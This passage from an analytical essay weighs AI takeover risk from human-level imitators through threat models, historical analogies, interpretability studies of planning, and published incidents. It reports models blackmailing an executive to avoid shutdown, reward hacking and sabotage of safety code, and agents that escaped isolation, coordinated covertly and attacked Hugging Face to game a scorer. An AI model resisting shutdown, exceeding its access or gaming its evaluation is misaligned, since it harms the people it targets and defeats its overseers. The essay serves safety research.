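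Some research can be divided effectively among many workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings in a common forum. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked 800 hours in total. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had about ten times as much working time, so the result doesn't show that they had better ideas.

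A large group can also perform nearly as well as a much more skilled individual. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he had to work extremely hard. In 2025, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, to a draw.

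Few of those voters could have lasted long on their own against either champion. But the crowd in 1999 had strong young players as official advisers, including fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, whose analysis helped others organise theirs. Fifty thousand copies of one average player would have less to teach each other, because they would tend to overlook the same moves.

Copies could look further ahead by dividing up the search, but the gain is modest. If a chess player considers three moves in each position, looking one move further means examining three times as many positions, so 30,000 copies could look about nine moves further than one copy could in the same time. With 30 moves to consider in each position, they could look only about three moves further. The search is harder to divide in an office than in chess, because nobody can list every move open to another party, such as a landlord.

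Number and speed don't make planners of human ability superhuman if the test is what the best manager could find with enough time. But someone who has to respond to their plan by tomorrow may not be able to find it in time, so the distinction makes little practical difference to that person.

Having many copies helps most when a single success is enough. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into a bank's computers, 30,000 copies have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if each copy also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting the bank, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will, so having many copies is a handicap when a single failure ruins the plan. A takeover involves both kinds of task, since the planners need to find an opening and keep their plan secret until they use it.

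The copies' similarity also changes this calculation. If the manager would never betray a secret, perhaps none of her copies would, however many there are. If she would certainly report the plot, all of them would, and it would fail as soon as it began.

AI research may be the most important task for a large population of human-level AIs to speed up, because it could produce a superhuman planner. The AIs might not have to outplan humanity themselves if they could build a system that would. According to Soni, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, although humans were involved in every part of the work.

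If AIs that imitate people tried to build a more capable system, they would have the same problem as human developers in making it pursue the goals they intend. An imitator with a person's caution might hesitate to build an AI it could not control, but the record of human developers suggests that some imitators would build it anyway.

### Conquests and coups

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo pointed out that small groups of people have conquered huge regions without planning better than any human. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515. Kokotajlo argued that the conquerors had better technology and strategic cunning than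 their opponents, but not enormously better, and that a small AI might likewise take over in mildly favourable circumstances.

Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attribute much of the Spaniards' success to disease and to indigenous allies, who greatly outnumbered them. Tens of thousands of these allies took part in the final siege of the Aztec capital, after smallpox had swept through it. The Inca Empire had just been through a civil war, which an epidemic may have helped to cause. After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

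Disease explains less of Afonso's success, but he mostly took ports that he could attack and supply by sea, not large inland empires. None of the three conquered the world, and each had the backing of a kingdom that could send more ships.

These cases weaken the claim that human-like planning is harmless, because they show that planners of human ability can win against great odds. They are weaker evidence for the power of numbers, since the conquerors were few and relied on recruiting people who already hated the local rulers. Imitators could also try to recruit allies, and Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit humans through deception, threats and genuine promises. The office manager is probably a less talented recruiter than Cortés was, but a language model trained on the writing of millions of people has also learned from people more persuasive than the manager.

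Coups are a more common way for a small group to take power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. That rate probably overstates how easy coups are, because plotters tend to act when they expect to win. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argued that a coup succeeds largely by convincing the rest of the army that it is bound to succeed, since nobody wants to be on the losing side. This takes good timing and control of information, but not superhuman planning.

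A coup takes over a state that already has an army, a tax office and a population used to obeying it. No comparable world government exists for an AI to seize. Coup leaders also often lose power later, so most coups are reversible in a way that an AI takeover would not be.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace them. A reader of *How dangerous is human-level AI?* similarly argued that loyal robots would not rebel or leave for a better salary. Even without faulty goals, perfectly obedient AI copies of an ordinary officer could keep a human dictator in power.

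### Computers, rivals and trade

The imitators would still depend on hardware that people build and maintain. Altair observes that a human-level AI would not survive for long if it killed everyone before working out how to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* asks whether Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would need to do only desk and online work. Mining copper and repairing power lines, for example, are hard to do remotely.

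But an AI group could take control without killing the people it depends on. It could pay or force them to maintain its computers. Its dependence on human labour therefore protects people better against extinction than against takeover, at least until robots can do the work.

People could also switch the computers off, but Karnofsky doubts that this would be enough. Human allies could rent servers for the AI systems under their own names, or the systems could exploit security holes to appear to work for the company while doing something else. He compares the AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to win together. He thinks we would probably see some warning signs but might not act on them in time.

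Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg reached a related conclusion in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013). They judged emulation comparatively safe if people can enforce their property rights over computing power, and more likely to destabilise the world if computing power is easy to steal. They also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The same reasoning applies to imitators. The company can shut down ten thousand copies confined to its own servers, but if they can break into other servers, it no longer controls how many there are.

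Other AI systems might defend people. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments does not help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. That is true given his premise, but the argument depends heavily on it. An imitator trained by a different company, on different people, has no obvious reason to support the copies of one office manager, since they could offer it little that its owners could not.

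Rival AIs defend much better against numbers than against superhuman planning. If a hundred million imitators attack and a hundred million equally able ones defend, the attackers have no general advantage. An AI that finds much better plans could win with equal forces or persuade the defenders to change sides. Rivals offer less protection if one company gets far ahead of the others, or if attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons.

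Trade gives human-level planners another reason not to attempt a takeover. If they work faster and more cheaply than people, they can earn a great deal without fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued that allowing AI systems to own property and make contracts would give them something to lose in a conflict. They would then need better odds of winning before a takeover was worth attempting. This should work best on planners that are unsure of winning, and human-like planners are more likely to be unsure than superhuman ones.

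Trade can be profitable even when one side is better at everything, because each side gains by concentrating on what it does relatively well. But people might not earn enough to live on, and trading with them might not remain more profitable than taking what they have. The argument is therefore more convincing for the early years, when the imitators still need people, than for a later economy in which robots maintain the computers.

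### Losing control without a seizure of power

People could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. David Krueger, who in 2019 feared that imitators would learn superhuman planning, later co-wrote a paper whose argument does not depend on such planning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

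The process might begin when the office manager's company replaces her with the imitator because it is cheaper, and the company's suppliers do the same. Directors who insist on checking every decision lose business to competitors who don't. Eventually the government collects most of its revenue from companies that employ hardly anyone, so it depends less on keeping voters prosperous. Companies can then lobby for rules that make human oversight even rarer. Each step makes sense to the person who takes it, and the manager could have made any of the plans involved.

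Numbers and speed matter here because they make it cheap to replace people. The imitators do not have to share a goal or keep a secret for this to happen. Rival AIs offer little protection, since competition between them drives the replacement.

It is less clear that the loss would be permanent. People would still own companies and hold elections, and AI systems that served them well could warn them and help them coordinate. Countries have also restricted profitable activities before, such as child labour. Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues would reply that these remedies work through the same institutions that are becoming less responsive, so people would need to use them early. It is hard to say how early, because every stage would look like ordinary economic growth to many people at the time.

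If people lost the ability to reverse the process, the outcome would be very close to a takeover, even though nobody had attempted one. This could happen even if all the imitators kept behaving like conscientious office managers, as Cohen expected them to.

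## Can observation tell faulty goals from superhuman planning?

A company can watch what its imitator does, but that behaviour depends on both the imitator's goal and its planning. Suppose the office imitator signs a ten-year lease where the manager would have signed for one year. The company couldn't tell why from the lease alone. The imitator may value stability too much, which is an error in its goal. It may have foreseen that rents will double, which would be better planning than the manager's. Or it may be copying some cautious manager from its training data.

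### Many goals fit one record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which scores what the person does in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

p(R) = π

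"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what the person being watched would do in every situation.

A strong chess player, for example, fits at least three pairs.

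| Goal | Planning |
|---|---|
| To win | Good: finds the best move for the goal |
| To lose | Perfectly bad: always finds the worst move for the goal |
| None | A fixed rule supplies a move for each position |

Changing how the game is won does not help an observer tell the first two players apart. If the organisers announce that whoever gets checkmated wins, the first player tries to get checkmated. The second still wants to lose, so he now tries to deliver checkmate, but he is so bad at it that he gets checkmated instead. The third plays as before, unless his rule also covers this case, in which case he plays like the other two.

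Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle the matter. The second pair is the first with a minus sign on both the goal and the planner, so their descriptions are almost equally long. The third is also short, because one can take whatever short program produces the moves and declare that it has no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the account most people would call correct is longer than the third, since it has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of those people would have to state how much of each price was bias and how much was taste.

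Cohen's imitator only has to predict what the manager would do, which doesn't require separating her goals from her limits, so the result does not count against it. The result does matter to anyone inspecting the imitator to learn how it would behave with more power or better planning, because the pairs that fit the same behavior today could then lead to very different outcomes.

It also affects judgements about goals more than judgements about planning. Even a player who wants to lose has to work out the winning move in order to play it, so excellent moves are evidence of excellent analysis somewhere, whatever the player's goal. Poor moves are much weaker evidence of poor analysis, because the player may not be trying to win.

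### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The argument about simplicity may be too strong, because it would also apply to physics. Physics explains events through laws acting on initial conditions, and someone could equally put every event into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty. Physicists still make progress by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann also show only that the correct account of a person is complicated. They need to show that it is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the same behaviour. If people act as they do because of their real goals and limits, the correct account might be the shortest.

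These replies are fairly good reasons to reject the idea that the player has no goal. They are weaker against the idea that he wants to lose and always plans against his own goal, because that explanation is about as simple as the one in which he wants to win. But we can reject it without appealing to simplicity if we assume that people are usually somewhat good at getting what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions of this kind are the way to make progress, and think people rely on shared ones whenever they judge each other's motives. Owain Evans and colleagues had already built some into software in 2015. They assumed that people have particular weaknesses, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred these together with people's preferences.

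Suppose the manager turns down a two-year contract that costs more this quarter but saves money later. Either she does not look past this quarter, or she dislikes being tied to a supplier. The observer then offers her another two-year contract that saves money immediately. If she accepts, her first refusal is better explained by a short horizon, and if she refuses again, by a dislike of being tied to a supplier. Two offers are enough only because the observer assumed that nothing else could explain her choices.

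The same assumptions are riskier for an AI. An inspector who assumes that an imitator has human limits has already taken Cohen's side of the disagreement. But if the inspector allows for any possible limits, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again. A reasonable compromise is to assume that the imitator plans roughly the same way in each test, and then change something that should affect its behavior under one explanation but not the others.

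### Changing the forecast or the horizon

In the case of the ten-year lease, the company could run tests that change what the imitator expects. In one test, the company could give the imitator good evidence that rents will fall. In another, it could announce that the office will close in two years.

| Why the imitator signs long leases | If rents will fall | If the office will close in two years |
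|---|---|---|
| It copies cautious managers out of habit | Long lease | Long lease |
| It values the stability of the office too much | Long lease | Short lease |
| It foresees that rents will rise | Short lease | Short lease |

The results would distinguish between the three explanations if the imitator didn't realise it was being tested. A hidden planner that did realise could give whatever answer looked most like the manager's. A good property analyst can also foresee a rise in rents, so the bottom row is evidence of planning but not of superhuman planning.

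Researchers have run tests of this type in simple games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) varies what a family of language models is told about how long a game will last, and asks the models what they expect other players to do. It also describes a benchmark by Affonso (2026), covering 25 models and 38 games, in which the models stop cooperating in the last round when a game has a known end. One would expect this of a player who cooperates for the sake of later rounds, since no rounds follow the last one.

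Cheating in the last round, however, takes only one step of foresight. A player who reasons further will expect the other side to cheat in the last round, so will cheat in the round before it, and so on backwards. The round when cheating begins is a rough measure of how far ahead a player reasons, but only if the player cares about nothing except points. Someone who values fairness may cooperate to the end however far ahead they can see. A model may also cheat early because it has read that this is the textbook answer, without reasoning ahead itself.

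Reasoning through more steps does not always make for better planning, either. In a "beauty contest" game, each player usually picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest guess to two thirds of the average wins. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that leading models guessed around 18 in an earlier study, while people guessed 37. Under the usual rules, the best guess against people who average 37 is about 25, so the models reasoned about one step too far to play well against people.

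### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If the company's imitator was also trained with reinforcement learning, engineers can give the same lease to the base model. If the base model sometimes signs long leases, it probably learned to do so from people. If it never does in many attempts, the reward is a more likely source of the behavior.

Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison for mathematics and programming, and found that reinforcement mostly made existing solutions more frequent. But the frequency of a behaviour doesn't show whether the goal or the planning changed. Suppose the base model signs long leases 5 percent of the time and the reinforced model does so 60 percent of the time. If the increase is the same whether rents later rise or fall, the model has probably come to favour long leases as such. If the increase appears only where rents later rise, the model has become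 better at predicting when a long lease will save money.

It would be more useful still to compare how far ahead the two versions look, but no one seems to have done so. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests a reason to expect a difference. While a model learns to predict text, it is given the correct words up to each point, even if it would have written something else. If it fails to prepare for the word "accountant" by writing "an", the training text supplies the "an" anyway. In many kinds of reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation hurts its later output, and it may face more pressure to plan. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

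### Tracing a reply to its training data

Another approach is to ask which training texts made a reply more likely. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function approximates how the model's output would change if its training data included a given text once more:

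influence ≈ g(reply) · H⁻¹ · g(text)

Here g(reply) is the direction to shift the parameters to make the reply more likely, and g(text) is the same for the training text. If the two directions agree, learning from the text also makes the reply more likely. H describes how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters move, so dividing by it accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains them. For 52 billion parameters, H would have about 3 × 10^21 entries, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation.

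One of the replies they studied came from an AI assistant that had just been told it would be shut down and asked for its consent. It refused and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal, who seems lonely, is sorry that the crew cannot stay. The next two were a story about a man close to death in a desert and an account of chronic illness told by the parts of a body. These texts share few words with the reply but have a similar theme. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts only shared short phrases with the reply. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about a struggling coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

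Grosse and colleagues thought imitation explained this reply better than planning did. That seems right for a 2023 model that only wrote text. But a planner that wanted to survive could have learned about survival from the same stories, so tracing the reply to them doesn't rule out a planner. They acknowledged that a model might give harmless answers to hide its aims, which they thought very unlikely at the time but hard to rule out directly.

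The method was also limited technically, because Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and examined only some of the parameters. They expected it to miss the formation of complex circuits, which is presumably how a learned planner would arise. They traced the reply through the pretrained model, although the assistant that wrote it had been trained further. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since added far more reinforcement learning and given their systems the means to act. A tool for explaining a current system's behaviour would have to trace that behaviour to rewarded actions as well as to texts.

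### Finding look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. The researchers removed the search, leaving a network that takes in a position and immediately outputs a move. The network had learned by copying the choices of an earlier version that did search, so it imitates a planner, though not a human one.

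They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker network did not. Their evidence came from three kinds of experiment, all concerning the third move of the solution, which is the network's next move after its opponent replies.

1. They replaced the network's internal signals for one square with signals from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the third move would land cut the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. The most important of the unrelated squares would have taken it only to about 37 percent.
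2. They found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking a single number in it, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, would take a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
3. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal signals, to name the square where the third move would land. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

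This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, because the first two experiments changed which moves it played. It is not evidence of superhuman look-ahead, since even a casual player often considers what to do after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, and they chose unusually complex positions. They also caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from the result.

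Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. That is slightly further than the four to six moves that van Opheusden and colleagues inferred for people playing four-in-a-row, but they studied a different game and used a different measure. Strong chess players can also see much further than seven moves when each reply is forced.

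A plan inside a network doesn't necessarily decide what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network had the right move at some layer but a different one by the end. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in these positions. The last layers shifted towards safer play, and most of the abandoned solutions involved giving up a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's signals away from safer play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles whose solutions it had abandoned.

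This matters for an imitator that seems to plan as cautiously as the manager. Its caution could come from weak planning or from a habit that overrides stronger planning, and an inspector who looked only at its actions would not see the difference. If the caution is a habit, a little further training might be enough to remove it.

### Finding planned words in language models

Language models write one word at a time, but they sometimes prepare for a word well before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They trained a second, more readable model to stand in for parts of the first, and used it to find internal signals that correspond to particular ideas. When a first line ended in "grab it", signals for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model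 began the second line.

Suppressing the signal for "rabbit" led the model to write a line that ended in "habit" instead, with different words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted a signal for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. So the signals affected what the model wrote. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

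In 2026, Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning, under which an internal signal for a future word must cause the model both to write that word and to prepare the words before it. They tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The one with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right, helped by its signals for "accountant". In couplets, the larger models often chose a rhyme in advance but did little to prepare the words before it.

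Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how easily an observer can mistake stored information for a plan. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's signals at the line break, and the probes did well in large Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They then swapped in the signals from a poem with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, it had almost no effect, because those models used the earlier word they had to rhyme with instead of the information stored at the line break. The swaps covered only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 percent is rough.

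Anyone who writes couplets prepares rhymes this way, and the planning spans about eight words or pieces of words. Together with the chess results, these studies are strong evidence that networks can learn to plan without being programmed to, but they give no reason to think that networks plan better than people.

### Comparing look-ahead with people's

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, compared language models with people more directly. They had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to measure human planning. For the 14 models whose full written reasoning was available, they used another model to list every sequence of moves considered in that reasoning.

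The models looked between 1.00 and 3.48 moves ahead on average, compared with four to six for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for that. Unlike people, the models also made little use of the deeper moves they considered. For every model tested, a formula that ignored everything beyond the first move predicted the model's choices better than one that used the whole search. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the first-move formula was right 1,236 times and the whole-search formula 512 times.

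This counts against the idea that reasoning models already plan further than people, at least in a game they are unlikely to have seen much of. But the two depths are not quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues measured the models' depth from their written reasoning, while the human depth was inferred from people's moves. A model could also look ahead without writing it down, as the chess network does. The analysis left out the tournament's commercial models, such as GPT-5, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. There are also stronger models now.

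The comparison also depends on which people the model is compared with. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a program looking one move ahead predicted newcomers' choices slightly better than one looking three moves ahead, so a model that looks three moves ahead plans further ahead than a beginner but less far than a practised player. For takeover, the relevant comparison is with the best human planners, and none of these studies makes it.

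Planning well depends on judgment as well as on how many steps ahead the planner looks. Leela's network, without its search, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which very few people reach, and its skill at judging positions must account for much of that. An office imitator that looked only two steps ahead could still out-plan every manager if it judged contracts far better than they do. The direct test of superhuman planning is still whether the best people, given enough time, could match the plan. This test is feasible for a lease but much harder for a ten-year business strategy, because nobody can check which plan was better until the ten years are over.

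The table below sets out what the two dangers predict for each kind of observation. The last column gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Observation | Human-like planning with faulty goals predicts | Superhuman planning predicts | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of ordinary behaviour that matches the manager's | Yes, if the faults rarely matter | Yes, if the planner is hiding or the work is easy | Hardly at all |
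| A single harmful act, such as emptying the reserve fund | Possible | Possible | Hardly at all |
| Plans change when the forecast or the horizon changes | Yes, for consequences a person could foresee | Yes, including consequences no person foresaw | Weakly, unless the test includes consequences that people miss |
| A behaviour becomes common only after reinforcement learning | Yes, if the reward favours the fault | Yes, if the plan earns more | Weakly; better if it appears only where it pays |
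| Training texts with a similar theme made a reply more likely | Yes | Possible, since a planner learns from the same texts | Weakly; it mainly supports copying |
| Signals for future moves or words affect the output | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |
| A better plan appears inside the network, but the network does something else | Possible | Possible, if caution or concealment overrides it | Weakly; it shows that behaviour understates ability |
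| Look-ahead is deeper than the best people's, on problems with no shortcut | No | Often, though good judgement could replace depth | Strongly if found, weakly if not |
| The best people, with the same information and ample time, cannot match the plan | No | Yes | Very strongly, but it reveals nothing about the goal |

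## What do tests and incidents with current systems show?

Since 2025, AI companies and outside testers have published cases in which language models blackmailed people, cheated on tests or broke into computers. Some took place in invented settings and some on the live internet. For each case, it helps to ask whether a skilled person could have thought of the plan, and whether the apparent goal resembled a human motive, the assigned task or the score the model expected to get for the task.

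Conclusions about a model's goals are tentative because different goals can produce the same behaviour. But current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators more evidence than behaviour alone. When this section says a model "wanted" or "believed" something, it means the model wrote that it did. Nearly all of these models were first trained to imitate human writing and then trained with reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about systems trained in both ways, not about systems trained only to imitate.

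### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industry. Emails in its inbox showed that an executive with different priorities planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair.

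Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Blackmail almost disappeared when nobody planned to replace the model and its goal was compatible with the company's. Many models still blackmailed the executive when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, which looks more like self-preservation than an attempt to achieve that goal.

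Any clerk with a grudge who had read both sets of emails could have come up with the plan, so this is human-like planning with a motive that people also have. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic attributing the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. That may fairly describe what the models wrote, but the strategy was only a step or two long.

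The scenario may also have prompted the behaviour. The inbox contained little besides a threat, a secret and a deadline, as in a thriller, and a model trained on stories may have continued the plot. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had placed the important facts unusually close together and left the model few milder options. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

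Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This complicates the explanation that the model was only playing along with a story, since one might then expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. The model itself sorted the runs into the two groups, so the comparison is not a proper experiment, and whatever made it treat a run as real could also have made it more likely to threaten someone. But the result does suggest that a model's good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

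### A bad character from narrow training

If the company retrained its office imitator only on a few thousand padded invoices, the model might learn to do more than pad invoices. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

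Researchers trained another version on the same flawed code, but in the requests, the user said the flaws were for a security class. This version showed no such change, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

A likely explanation is that a base model can write as many different characters, and further training changes how likely it is to write as each one. Suppose an honest assistant would produce a padded invoice one time in 100, and a crook one time in two. Each padded invoice in the training data then multiplies the odds of the crook by 50. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the honest assistant, two padded invoices shift them to 2.5 to 1 in favor of the crook. A crook also lies about other things, so the model becomes more likely to do so too.

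The model could instead have learned to be honest everywhere except in invoices, but that exception needs an extra rule. Cohen and Hutter relied on the same preference for a single rule without exceptions when they argued that an imitator would not plan perfectly in only a few contexts. Here that preference makes things worse, because it spreads a fault from one task to all of them.

Later work supports the explanation in terms of characters. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad medical advice instead of code, even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal signal in GPT-4o that grew stronger in the retrained models. In ordinary text, the signal was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. The team also found that a few hundred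 good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

The training text seems to matter too. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that contained different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about AI systems that misbehave made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Further training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

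Reinforcement learning can also bring out a bad character without anybody choosing harmful examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took a model that had been given information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 percent of the time. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly did not appear, apparently because cheating no longer implied a bad character.

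These results show that small changes in training can produce large changes in apparent goals. That weakens Cohen's view that complete apathy to human life would be an extreme and therefore unlikely error. It may be unlikely in a model trained only on data from well-adjusted people, but a base model has already learned to write as characters who have no concern for human life. None of the results shows advanced planning, however. Writing that AI should rule people takes no foresight, and inserting a flaw into code takes about as much foresight as a dishonest programmer has.

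### Human-like motives without a drive for power

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei doubted that training inevitably gives AI systems a general drive for power, and thought that people who expect this trust a tidy theoretical argument too much. But models learn a wide range of human-like motives and characters from their training text, and he thought some of these could be dangerous by themselves.

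Amodei thought a model might act out the AI rebellions in the science fiction it was trained on. It might carry a moral idea to an extreme, for example by deciding that humanity deserves extinction because of how people treat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and that it wins by defeating all the other players. He also thought a model could seek power because doing so is part of its character, without having reasoned that power would help with its goals.

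One reply is that people have always had such motives, and humanity has survived them. A fanatic is usually one person of ordinary ability, surrounded by people who disagree. A model that takes on a character and its motives from fiction halfway through a conversation may also lose them by the next one, before it can carry out a plan. Christina Lu and colleagues found in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that models drift away from their usual helpful character in emotional conversations and in discussions of their own nature, but mostly keep to it when they write code.

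This is a reasonable reply for a single copy of a model with human-level ability. It is weaker if the same training gave thousands of copies the same motive. Amodei was also writing about systems more capable than the best people. And a motive doesn't have to last in any one copy if copies can leave each other written instructions, as they did at OpenAI a few months later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

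In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tests. In each test, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work without access to each other or the open internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did instead. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into parts of its working systems and, according to OpenAI's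 technical report on the incident, downloaded four private collections of code. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any test. But from the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they had concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had described the motive as a search for answers to the tests, and Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack thought one agent "wasn't trying to break things".

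An AI sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or equipment that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
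| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis gave the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, which had itself taken part in the attack, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The numbers are therefore rough, but the general finding also rests on messages and reasoning that the investigators read themselves.

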